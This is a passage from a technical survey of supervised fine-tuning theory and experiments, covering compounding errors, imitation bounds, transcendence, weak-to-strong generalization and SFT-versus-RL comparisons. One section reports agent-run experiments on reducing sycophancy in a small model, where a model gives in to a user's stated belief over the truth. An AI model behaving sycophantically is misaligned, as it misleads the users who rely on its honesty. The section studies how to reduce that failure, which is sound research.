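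Rarity in the fine-tuning data increases the number of examples needed much more. If only one prompt in a thousand distinguishes the target from its competitor, ε falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 and the 550 examples become about 550,000. If no prompt distinguishes them, ε is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee for any n. Wang and colleagues also assume that the answers come from the target concept itself, which sets the source gap to zero. In addition, gradient descent is not exact Bayesian updating. Their bound on prediction error has another term, for imperfect concepts close to the target, which does not shrink as n grows if the definition of "close" stays fixed.

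They tested how much additional data from one source helps by fine-tuning two open models on random samples from a pool of about 300,000 instructions. Mistral-7B's average score across five benchmarks was 26.9 before training, 49.3 after 5,000 examples and 50.4 after 10,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 52.8, 61.7 and 65.6. The second 5,000 examples helped both models less than the first 5,000, and hardly helped Mistral-7B. These scores do not show whether the remaining errors come from the data source or from how well the models fit it.

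### Exposure bias and the length of an answer

Because SFT conditions every token on the demonstrated text before it, the model gets no training in continuing its own text. If it writes a wrong digit in the second line of a calculation, it must continue from a line that may be unlike anything in the demonstrations. Shen and colleagues argue that a model trained this way never learns to recover from its mistakes.

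Small error rates add up over a long answer. If a model has a 0.001 probability of making a slip at each token, independently of the others, it writes 100 tokens without a slip 90% of the time, 1,000 tokens 37% of the time and 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. An answer with a slip isn't necessarily bad, since many slips are harmless or easy to correct.

How much a slip costs depends on what the model does next. If each slip spoils one token, a 1,000-token answer has one bad token on average, and the damage grows in proportion to length. If a slip spoils everything after it, the expected number of bad tokens is about εT²/2, where ε is now the slip rate and T is the length. At a rate of 0.001 this comes to 0.05 for 10 tokens and about 5 for 100, so an answer ten times as long has about a hundred times the damage. (The growth slows for very long answers, because at worst the whole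 answer is bad.)

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound with this quadratic growth for learning from demonstrations in general, which includes SFT. No tighter bound holds in general if we know only the average error rate on the demonstrator's own path, because a problem with three states attains theirs.

#### When length does not matter

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a very different conclusion about the logarithmic loss, which is the one SFT uses. They consider a demonstrator who always makes the same choice in the same situation, and assume that one of the N candidate models equals this demonstrator. If the total reward for an answer is at most R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

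J(p_d) − J(p_θ) ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

The bound does not depend directly on the length of the answer. With R = 1, N = 1,000,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the model loses at most 0.014, whether an answer has ten tokens or ten thousand. Length can still loosen the bound by increasing R, if longer answers can receive more reward, or N, if longer tasks need a richer class of models. Foster and colleagues expect N not to grow too large for a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, because it uses the same parameters at every position.

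The proof considers whole answers instead of single tokens. The model and the demonstrator write the same text until the model first departs, so the chance of at least one departure is the same on either one's path. We can estimate this chance from the training data, which follow the demonstrator's path. It also limits how much the model loses on its own path, because an answer with no departure loses nothing and any other answer loses at most R. The proof therefore needs no assumption about how the model behaves after it departs.

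The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. The quadratic bound keeps the error rate per token the same as answers get longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. If the chance of any departure in an answer is 1.4% at both lengths and departures are independent, the rate per token is about 0.000014 for answers of 1,000 tokens and a tenth of that for answers of 10,000. The arithmetic with a rate of 0.001 is correct, but it assumes that the rate does not fall as answers get longer.

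Human writers do not always make the same choice, and for such demonstrators the guaranteed loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n. Foster and colleagues prove that this slower rate is unavoidable in general, and the lower bound that Wachi and colleagues report has the same form. If the reward for a whole answer is at most 1, length still does not matter. But if the reward for each token can be as high as 1, keeping the total loss below a fixed amount can take a number of demonstrations that grows as the square of the length. This is partly because the maximum total reward also grows with length. As a fraction of that maximum, the upper bound from Foster and colleagues is the same for short and long answers.

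Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Foster and colleagues, apparently this one, for an error bound that grows faster than length. The paper presents that bound as the accepted view, which its main theorem revises. It confirms quadratic growth only in particular cases, such as the varied demonstrator with a reward for every token. It is therefore a poor source for the general claim that SFT errors compound with length.

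Foster and colleagues' experiments are less clear than their theorems. They trained networks to imitate expert players in a walking simulation and an Atari game, and varied the length of an episode from 50 to 500 steps. Longer episodes made little difference in the simulation and helped slightly in the game. The one language task was to close sequences of brackets in the right order. A small transformer was trained on the output of an identical transformer that could already do the task, and the loss increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences needing a more complex model, and the size of the expert's weights, their stand-in for complexity, did grow with length. This is consistent with the theory, but length still mattered in the experiment most like SFT.

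#### When the model cannot represent its source

All these guarantees assume that some setting of the model's parameters matches the source exactly. This assumption fails if the model is too small, or if the writer knew something that the prompt leaves out, such as the contents of a file. Part of the fitting gap then remains no matter how much data the source provides, because even the best parameter setting differs from the source.

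Rohatgi and colleagues show that when no available model matches the source exactly, the error from SFT can grow with the number of tokens in the answer, T. They construct cases where some available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most ε² from the source, but minimising the SFT loss selects one whose squared distance is of order ε² × T, up to a constant limit. If ε² is 0.0001 and an answer has 1,000 tokens, the squared distance can rise to the order of 0.1. This happens because the forward KL divergence and the Hellinger distance rank imperfect models differently.

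Rohatgi and colleagues show that, with the same data, an existing statistical method called the ρ-estimator avoids the growth with length, but it requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models. They also prove that every objective that sums a separate loss for each token incurs a factor of order T in the worst case. For a simplified class of language models, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better.

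These are worst cases, and the result depends on the measure of mismatch. If the source is close to an available model in the χ² divergence, a stricter measure than the Hellinger distance, the guarantee again does not depend on answer length. Foster and colleagues also show that if training stops early, with the loss for a whole answer slightly above its minimum, the guarantee worsens only in proportion to that excess, without an additional factor of length. How serious exposure bias is for a particular language model therefore depends mainly on how well the model can represent its source, which none of these papers measures for a large model.

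### Can SFT never reach the optimum?

Shen and colleagues' "fundamental axiom" is that the data distribution p_d differs from the ideal distribution p*. This difference prevents SFT from ever reaching the optimum only if the source also earns less reward than the optimum, all further data comes from the same source, training uses the ordinary SFT loss, and people receive answers sampled directly from the model, with no program picking the best of several. If all of this holds and the model can represent the source, its expected reward in the running example approaches 0.60 as the dataset grows, and stays well below 0.81.

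Even then, "never" is strictly true only in the limit of a large dataset. In about 2% of random samples of ten answers, A appears so often that a model matching the sample's frequencies would have an expected reward above 0.81. A developer could not rely on such luck, and with a thousand answers the chance is negligible.

For some tasks, p_d equals p*. One example is multiplying two two-digit numbers when only the number is accepted as an answer. For 17 × 24, the policy with the highest utility answers 408 every time, and so does a calculator, so a dataset written by a calculator has zero source gap. There are only 90 × 90 = 8,100 such prompts, so a finite dataset can contain them all and leave no unseen mass. The model still has to fit the data, and some error remains because the softmax function, which turns its raw scores into probabilities, never gives any token a probability of exactly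 1. But the data doesn't limit how small this error can get.

The standard matters here too. Suppose the base model gets a multiplication problem right half the time. With a penalty of β = 0.2, the optimal model is right 99.3% of the time, because making occasional errors keeps it closer to the base model. The calculator is always right, so the source gap in expected reward is slightly negative, at −0.007.

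If the answer must also show the working, many different solutions are correct, and the source probably does not produce them in the same proportions as p*. This difference doesn't matter if all the solutions are correct and only correctness counts, but if shorter or clearer solutions are worth more, there is a source gap again.

The claim that a finite dataset never reaches the optimum is more plausible for advice, essays and other open-ended answers, at least under the highest-utility standard, because second-best answers are harder to weed out than multiplication errors. But whether there is a gap also depends on how the answers are produced and checked. If people replace the calculator and get 1% of the products wrong, the dataset contains about 81 errors, and a model that fits it perfectly repeats them. A developer can remove this gap by recomputing the products and correcting the wrong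 answers.

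## Can a fine-tuned model be better than its demonstrations?

A model trained by imitation can outperform the people it imitates. Chess models trained on the games of weak players have reached higher ratings than any player in the data. A model that fits its dataset perfectly also repeats the errors in it, so the quality of the demonstrations does limit SFT under certain conditions, but the chess experiment did not meet them.

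### The averaging argument

The SFT loss is lowest when the model equals the source p_d, and the expected reward of p_d is the average reward of the demonstrations. A perfectly fitted model is therefore only as good as the average demonstration, which has a reward of 0.60 in the running example.

*Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which every answer has a score, such as a toxicity rating. Developers often fine-tune on only the best-scoring answers. SFT gives each of these answers the same weight, so its optimum has their average quality. Li, Dong and colleagues call this limit the bounded-learning effect.

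Li and colleagues also cover models that fit the data only approximately. They use Pinsker's inequality to bound how far a model's expected reward can rise above or fall below its source's. At a divergence of 0.010, a model trained on the source in the example has an expected reward between 0.53 and 0.67. With rewards between 0 and 1, a model can beat its demonstrations by Δ only if its divergence from them, averaged over the prompts in the data, is at least 2Δ². A model can therefore do much better than its demonstrations on these prompts only by fitting them less closely. A gain of 0.2 requires a divergence of at least 0.08.

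The bound applies only to the prompts in the data. Li and colleagues write that it "does not establish an upper bound on performance for unseen prompts". Quality on new prompts depends on how the model generalises and could be higher or lower than the average.

Their own method relies on this. They add a goal in plain words to each prompt, such as an efficiency score above 0.82 for a piece of code, and train the model on answers that meet the goal. At test time they ask for the highest threshold used in training. Asking for slightly more improved the results a little, and asking for much more made them worse. This is weak evidence that the model surpassed its best data. If 0.82 was a real training threshold, the best group of demonstrations averaged more than 0.82, while the model averaged 0.71 on new problems (which may have been harder). The model did beat ordinary SFT on the same test,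 but that is easier than surpassing its best data.

### Sampling at a low temperature

The averaging argument assumes that people receive answers drawn from the model's own distribution. But the program that runs the model can sharpen that distribution first, using a setting called the temperature, τ. It commonly does this by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and renormalising. At τ = 1 the distribution is unchanged, and as τ approaches zero the program almost always picks the most probable option.

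*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) says that a model transcends its sources when it earns more expected reward than the best expert who contributed to its data. The paper proves that this cannot happen at temperature τ = 1 if every expert is equally likely to answer each prompt. The fitted model is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. The paper also proves that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would do so by always picking the most probable answer.

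A model trained on a single careless expert can outperform that expert. Suppose there are ten possible moves, and the expert plays the right one 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all ten. Overall, the expert plays the right move 46% of the time and each wrong move 6% of the time. A model that fits these probabilities and always takes the most probable move is right every time. With many experts, low-temperature sampling acts like a majority vote.

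A low temperature makes the writers' most common answer more likely, even if that answer is a mistake. In the running example the most probable answer is B, which is worth 0.6, so the vote does no better than the average. Moderate temperatures do slightly better, peaking at about 0.64, because they suppress C more than A. If the source were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) instead, the average would be 0.68 and the most probable answer, A, would be worth 1. If it were (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the average would be 0.38 and the most probable answer, C, would be worth 0.

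Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on game records from Lichess, an online chess server. The records gave only the moves and results as text, without the board or the rules, and each model was trained only on games by players rated at or below a cap. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 played at a rating of about 1500. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

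For the model with the lowest cap, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning, averaged over positions, from 37.8% to 40.0%. Most of this gain came from large improvements in a few positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose games through occasional blunders, which differ from player to player and so are rarely the most common move.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000, whereas a player rated 1000 does resemble a noisy player rated 1500. They found that moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher caps, as we would expect if this explanation were right. The evidence is thin, since there were only three models and the measure leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. They stress that their result shows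 that errors were removed and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning.

A vote also works only if different people often give the same answer. Many players make the same move, but two people almost never write the same essay, so the most probable essay is not one that a majority chose. A low temperature still favors the more probable tokens at each step, which may well correct a misspelling or a wrong date but is much less likely to find the better of two arguments. Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures helped several language models on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia, but its answers are short and so more likely to recur.

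### Combining what different writers know

The proof that a model cannot beat its best expert at τ = 1 assumes that all experts answer all kinds of prompts equally often. Real writers tend to write about what they know, so a model trained on many of them can do better overall than any one of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this gain skill selection.

Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 30% of medical ones, and a doctor is right on 30% of legal questions and 90% of medical ones. On an even mix of questions, each is right 60% of the time. If each writes 80% of the answers in their own field and 20% in the other's, a model that fits the data is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the questions in both fields, so it beats both writers even when sampled at a temperature of 1. If each wrote half the answers in both fields, the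 model would be right only 60% of the time. If they mostly wrote outside their own fields, it would do worse than either of them.

Abreu and colleagues prove a necessary condition for two writers, a and b. For each question, the condition multiplies a's advantage over b in expected reward by the difference between the probabilities that a and b wrote the answer. The average of this product across questions must be positive. In the example, it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

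This gain is consistent with the averaging argument. The demonstrations are also right 78% of the time, because the better writer in each field supplied most of them, so the model is exactly as good as its average demonstration. Any single writer would be right less often across both fields. The averaging argument therefore supports the claim that the model is no better than its demonstrations, but not the claim that it is no better than the people who wrote them.

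Abreu and colleagues created a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could know them from pretraining. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, on paragraphs about this network written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and their errors were independent, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own, as the theory predicts.

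In another test, the experts wrote more often about their own specialities. With enough experts, the model was almost always right, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to their specialities. Part of this gain may come from voting, since the experimenters used temperature zero unless they stated otherwise.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who someone's employer is, and another where that employer is based, but no expert knows both. The experimenters trained a larger model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, on all the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single expert could answer. Its accuracy on two-step questions that crossed specialities was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Rephrasing the single facts in various ways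 raised this to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%.

The bound does not apply to these prompts because they are unseen, and the model answered some questions that none of its writers could. But the experts in this test made no errors, and the model still got many answers wrong. Abreu and colleagues add that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

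### Strong models trained on weak labels

A pretrained model may already know more about a task than the people or models that label its fine-tuning data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether it can use that knowledge. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples with its own mistakes included, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. To measure success they used the performance gap recovered:

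PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when fine-tuned on correct labels and 70% when fine-tuned on the weak model's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A strong model that imitated the weak model perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was typically about 50% on 22 language datasets with two possible answers per question. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were closer in size. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment, it was only about 10%.

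The fitting gap from the earlier split is negative here because the student's departures from its source are mostly improvements. Burns and colleagues point out that with infinite data, a student fitted to the weak labels should imitate them perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the supervisor. Accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

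"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tests a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student on the language tasks, the term raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80%. With this term the loss is no longer lowest at p_d, so the first premise of the averaging argument fails. The term helped little, or did harm, when the two models were similar in size.

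Later work supports the view that the gain depends on an incomplete fit to the weak labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which adding examples labelled by the weak model eventually destroyed the gain, even with a large difference in capacity. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and likewise advises against training the student for too long. Although a larger dataset usually helps, adding weak labels past some point makes the student worse because it fits them too closely.

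*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the early improvement. In its simplified model, a network is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the correct answer is another direction at a distance d. Near the correct direction, training pulls the student towards it with strength at least μ × d, while the supervisor's errors push it away with strength at most φ. The pull is stronger as long as d is greater than φ/μ, so the student improves until it is about that close and then stalls. If μ is 1 and φ is 0.2, progress is guaranteed only down to a distance of 0.2, however many weak labels there are.

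The result holds only if the student starts close enough to the correct direction, and in this model pretraining puts it there. A student that starts from random parameters fails even with correct labels. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of intermediate pretraining checkpoints from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not beat their weak supervisors, but later ones did, and the change was fairly abrupt. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in other theories such gains can arise without pretraining, for instance through strong regularisation, so the role of pretraining is clearest for language models.

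It is less clear whether this would help people supervise a model that knows more than they do. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models had been pretrained on text by people who could do the tasks well, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A model that knows more than its supervisors may also have learned to predict human errors in detail, which would make those errors easier for it to copy than a small model's errors were for GPT-4.

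Another way to use weak labels is to discard the bad ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a predictor of whether each weak label is correct, keeps the labels predicted to be correct, and reports results close to those from training on correct labels. Filtering raises the average quality of the demonstrations, so the student can do well without exceeding that average.

### Eliciting a capability and creating one

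*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the hypothesis that fine-tuning on weak labels brings out knowledge from pretraining and teaches nothing entirely new. Li and Liu draw this distinction for post-training in general, between capability elicitation, which makes a model more reliable at behaviours it could already produce, and capability creation, which changes which behaviours it can produce.

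A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so almost any behaviour is one it "could already produce". Li and Liu therefore define accessible support as the behaviours a model can produce in practice, with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. They describe four regimes.

| Regime | The behaviour in the base model | What can make it frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | Common in ordinary sampling | Demonstrations or preferences that show it |
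| Tail reweighting | Rare, but appears in a large sample | A checker or reward that selects the rare successes |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Blocked by a series of unlikely steps | Search, tools or feedback on each step |
| Unsupported | No probability at all | New information, more pretraining or a different model |

An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so a developer with a checker can find it. A solution that needs five steps in a row, each with a probability of 0.01, appears only about once in ten billion samples. But if something can check each step before the next one starts, the same base model needs about 100 attempts per step on average, or about 500 in total.

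Making a rare answer more likely can look like giving the model a new ability. Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.001 and a competing answer with probability 0.5, and the rare answer's reward is higher by 1. The exponential tilt multiplies the rare answer's odds against its competitor by exp(1/β). Those odds start at 1 to 500, so the rare answer becomes the more likely of the two only if β is below about 0.16. At β = 0.2 it is 0.3 times as likely as its competitor, but at β = 0.1 it is 44 times as likely. A benchmark score could jump between these two settings, although the base model could already give the answer about once in a thousand attempts.

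SFT has no such threshold. If a developer samples many answers, keeps the rare correct ones and fine-tunes on them, the loss is lowest when the model always gives those answers, however unlikely they were before. Li and Liu conclude that reinforcement learning should be compared with SFT on these selected samples, since ordinary demonstrations may not contain the rare successes. They also argue that SFT can do more than elicit behaviours the base model already has. Demonstrations from a stronger model, or from a long search, can show behaviours that the base model would practically never produce.

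Their boundary between elicitation and creation is hard to apply. They concede that accessible support depends on the sampling method, how answers are judged and the compute budget, and that no single estimator defines it. The answer with a probability of 0.001 is within reach of a developer who can draw 1,000 samples, but it has only a 1% chance of appearing in ten. The unsupported regime is also an idealisation, since a softmax never gives a text a probability of exactly zero. The distinction is still useful if anyone who claims creation reports the compute budget at which the base model failed.

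### Where a ceiling remains

The averaging argument holds for a model that fits its source exactly. When sampled at a temperature of 1, such a model is as good as the average demonstration on the prompts that the data cover. This does not rule out SFT producing a model better than the people who wrote its data, and the room for improvement depends on the task.

When answers are short and errors are scattered, as in multiplication or simple facts, errors in the demonstrations need not limit the model much in practice. If several people answer each multiplication question and rarely make the same mistake, the most probable answer is nearly always correct, so a model that chooses it can be almost perfect even if 1% of the products in the data are wrong. If they all forget to carry the same digit, the wrong answer becomes the most common one, and the model repeats it. Better answers must then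 come from writers who know the subject and supply most of the answers about it, or from what the model learned in pretraining. The weak-to-strong results suggest that pretraining can help a good deal, but that long training on the faulty answers gradually removes the benefit.

The ceiling is hardest to avoid for advice, essays and other open-ended answers. Voting helps little with these, and a writer's judgement about what makes a good answer affects every demonstration. A model might still generalise past its writers, but the evidence is weak. In the closest test, on preferences between chatbot answers, the strong model recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and its task was to judge answers rather than write them.

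Some tasks have a stricter limit. If neither the writers nor the base model can produce a proof with a practical amount of time and compute, SFT on the writers' answers gives no signal towards finding one, whatever the temperature. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts has the same problem, because no attempt succeeds and earns a reward. This limit comes from what the writers and the model can produce, and has little to do with the difference between p_d and p*.

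## How much does the supervised objective cost in experiments?

Most experiments that compare SFT with another training method change both the data and the objective, so they cannot show which change caused the difference in results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) came closer to separating the two effects by keeping the objective fixed and varying the data.

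### A search restricted to plain SFT

Their "researchers" are AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An agent proposes a training method, applies it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, gets a score from a separate evaluator, and then tries something else. The ablation repeats this search with some methods forbidden. It covers sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth) in Qwen3.5-2B, a two-billion-parameter model.

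The score is the share of the safety headroom that a method closes. Headroom is the distance between the untrained model's score on a benchmark and a perfect score of 1:

headroom closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.55 closes 0.15 of the 0.60 gap, or 25%. Chen and colleagues combine the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which one bad result pulls down sharply. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 14%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

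Four searches used the same model, benchmarks, judges and computing budget per method. No method could copy answers from a stronger model, and a method counted only if it did not significantly lower the model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The table gives the best result from each search and the same method's results on two of the benchmarks.

| Objective allowed | Data allowed | Headroom closed | Feedback benchmark | ELEPHANT benchmark |
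|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | Public datasets, unedited | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Plain SFT | Anything the agents could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT plus a KL term | Anything the agents could build | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any | Anything the agents could build | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The KL term compares the model in training with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Agents could use it as an anchor or as a consistency term. An anchor keeps the model's token probabilities near the copy's on ordinary text. A consistency term typically trains the model to produce the same probabilities for a question that includes the user's opinion as the copy produces for the question without it. Of the 151 methods in this search that passed the capability check, 127 used a KL objective, including the best one.

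Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data, and that no choice of data lets plain SFT express what the KL term adds. The contrast between 4.5% and 18.7% isolates the objective fairly well, because both searches had the same freedom over data. But the claim about what SFT can express is too strong. A forward KL term towards the copy has the same minimum as SFT on unlimited answers sampled from the copy, and the agents were free to sample such answers. The KL term still gives a more precise training signal, because it uses the copy's probability for every token in the vocabulary, while a sampled answer shows only one token at each position. That precision could matter a great deal in 30 minutes of training.

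The rest of the gain, to 26.4%, came mostly from a better teacher. Of the unrestricted methods, 74% used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal activations. The winning method steered a teacher away from sycophancy and then trained the model towards that teacher. A steered teacher is a better source, so the need for this part of the gain was arguably not caused by a weakness in the SFT objective.

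The geometric mean also makes the difference look larger. On the feedback benchmark, plain SFT with public data closed about 60% as much headroom as the unrestricted search did. SFT's total is low because it closed almost none of the headroom on ELEPHANT.

Each search ran only once, and one result suggests noise. The agents with free choice of data finished 1.5 points below the public-data search, even though they could have used the same public datasets. Chen and colleagues also repeated the unrestricted search without some of the agents' tools, such as web access or the forum where they shared results. After 150 methods, the searches with no limit on the objective had closed between 17.1% and 29.4% of the headroom, while the two plain SFT searches had closed only 2.9% and 6.0%. Plain SFT therefore probably does worse for this model and this failure, but how much worse is uncertain. The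 comparison also covers only the benchmarks that the agents were optimising, not held-out ones.

Because stronger teachers were banned, plain SFT could use only public text, templates and the answers of a two-billion-parameter model. Data written by a stronger model might have closed much more of the gap. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 and could change only the training data. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an audit of ten alignment failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This test did not compare objectives, and the checkpoint had already had some alignment training, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that changing the data generally has little effect.

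### Generalisation under SFT and reinforcement learning

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, using either SFT or reinforcement learning (RL), and tested it under changed rules. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model learns to turn "north" or "east" in training and must use "left" and "right" in the test. SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of compute.

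With text input, reinforcement learning raised success on the changed card game from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. On the changed navigation task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, and SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The versions with images showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning failed on the card game without prior SFT, because the model's rambling answers made it impossible to extract a reward.

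The two methods did not use the same data, however. SFT trained on one correct answer per prompt, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, messages from a checker and several chances to revise. The chances to revise mattered, since reinforcement learning improved performance on the changed card game by 5.99 points with ten checks per problem but by only 0.48 points with one. Chu and colleagues therefore also tried SFT on flawed attempts with the checker's messages included. Performance under the changed rule still fell, which they attributed to the nature of SFT rather than the data. But the training prompts still stated only one rule.

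Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether that fixed rule was the problem. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After training with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", both models failed completely when the prompt renamed the commands. When Lin and colleagues scored answers to the renamed prompt by the old names, success was 93% for Qwen and 90% for Llama. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied during training. When the names varied between training examples, success with new names rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, with no change to the loss function.

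The card game was harder to fix. The table gives success rates for Llama.

| Training | Training rule | All face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| SFT on answers, varied rules | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| SFT on reasoning and answers, varied rules | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
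| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

Varied rules alone barely helped when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, the test that Chu and colleagues had used. The model had probably not practised arithmetic with numbers above 10. Adding written reasoning helped much more, but the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had already been through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers per problem and kept the correct ones. So the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises about as well as one from reinforcement learning, but in this experiment it needed data from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

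SFT's better result on Sokoban is also less impressive than it looks, at least for Llama, because the reinforcement learning run it beat had not learned the task properly. After that run, Llama solved only 43% of puzzles like those in its training set. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests, which inflates all the scores.

They also tried adding a KL term towards the base model, but it worked much less well than in the sycophancy experiment. At the strongest setting, Llama's success rate with renamed Sokoban commands rose from zero to between 9% and 77%, but its success rate with the original commands fell from 92% to 78%. On the card game, its success rate under the training rule fell from 71% to 10%. The KL term limits how much a model can change from the base model, so it suits a small correction to behaviour better than learning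 a new game.

#### Matching the amount of data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on many attempts per problem, while SFT usually trains on one solution. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this difference. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems and tested on twelve other reasoning tasks, where reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found, nearly matched reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 wrong attempts, so that SFT used as many attempts in total as reinforcement learning, closed the remaining gap. When a tenth of this larger dataset was replaced with answers from a bigger model, Qwen3-14B,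 SFT outperformed reinforcement learning.

Only about 28% of the attempts in the largest dataset had the right final answer, so a model that fitted the dataset perfectly would often be wrong on the training problems. The model trained on it still did well on other tests, which is further evidence against applying the averaging argument to new prompts. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong attempts still contain useful steps.

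Some of the differences may come from answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, a model trained with SFT on single solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1, far below what guessing would give. A model that had only lost some reasoning ability would score higher, so the scoring program probably could not extract an answer from most of its output.

This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to giving both objectives equal data, but the best SFT datasets again came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. SFT can copy what reinforcement learning finds, with little loss in generalisation, but the experiment doesn't show how well SFT would do if nobody had run reinforcement learning first.

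The length of training complicates all these comparisons. Yu and colleagues describe one study in which performance on unfamiliar tasks fell early in SFT and later recovered (Ren and colleagues, 2026), and another in which it first improved and then declined (Jin and colleagues, 2025). They suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the opposite results. A comparison made at only one point in training could therefore favour either side.

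### Stronger chatbots and unfamiliar facts

Two older results concern the choice of data for SFT, and neither compares SFT with another objective. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the models' outputs as competitive with ChatGPT's, but on tests of ability the models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the data covered well. They had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. ChatGPT was far better than the base models, so the shortfall was mainly a fitting gap, and using more capable base models helped more than adding imitation data.

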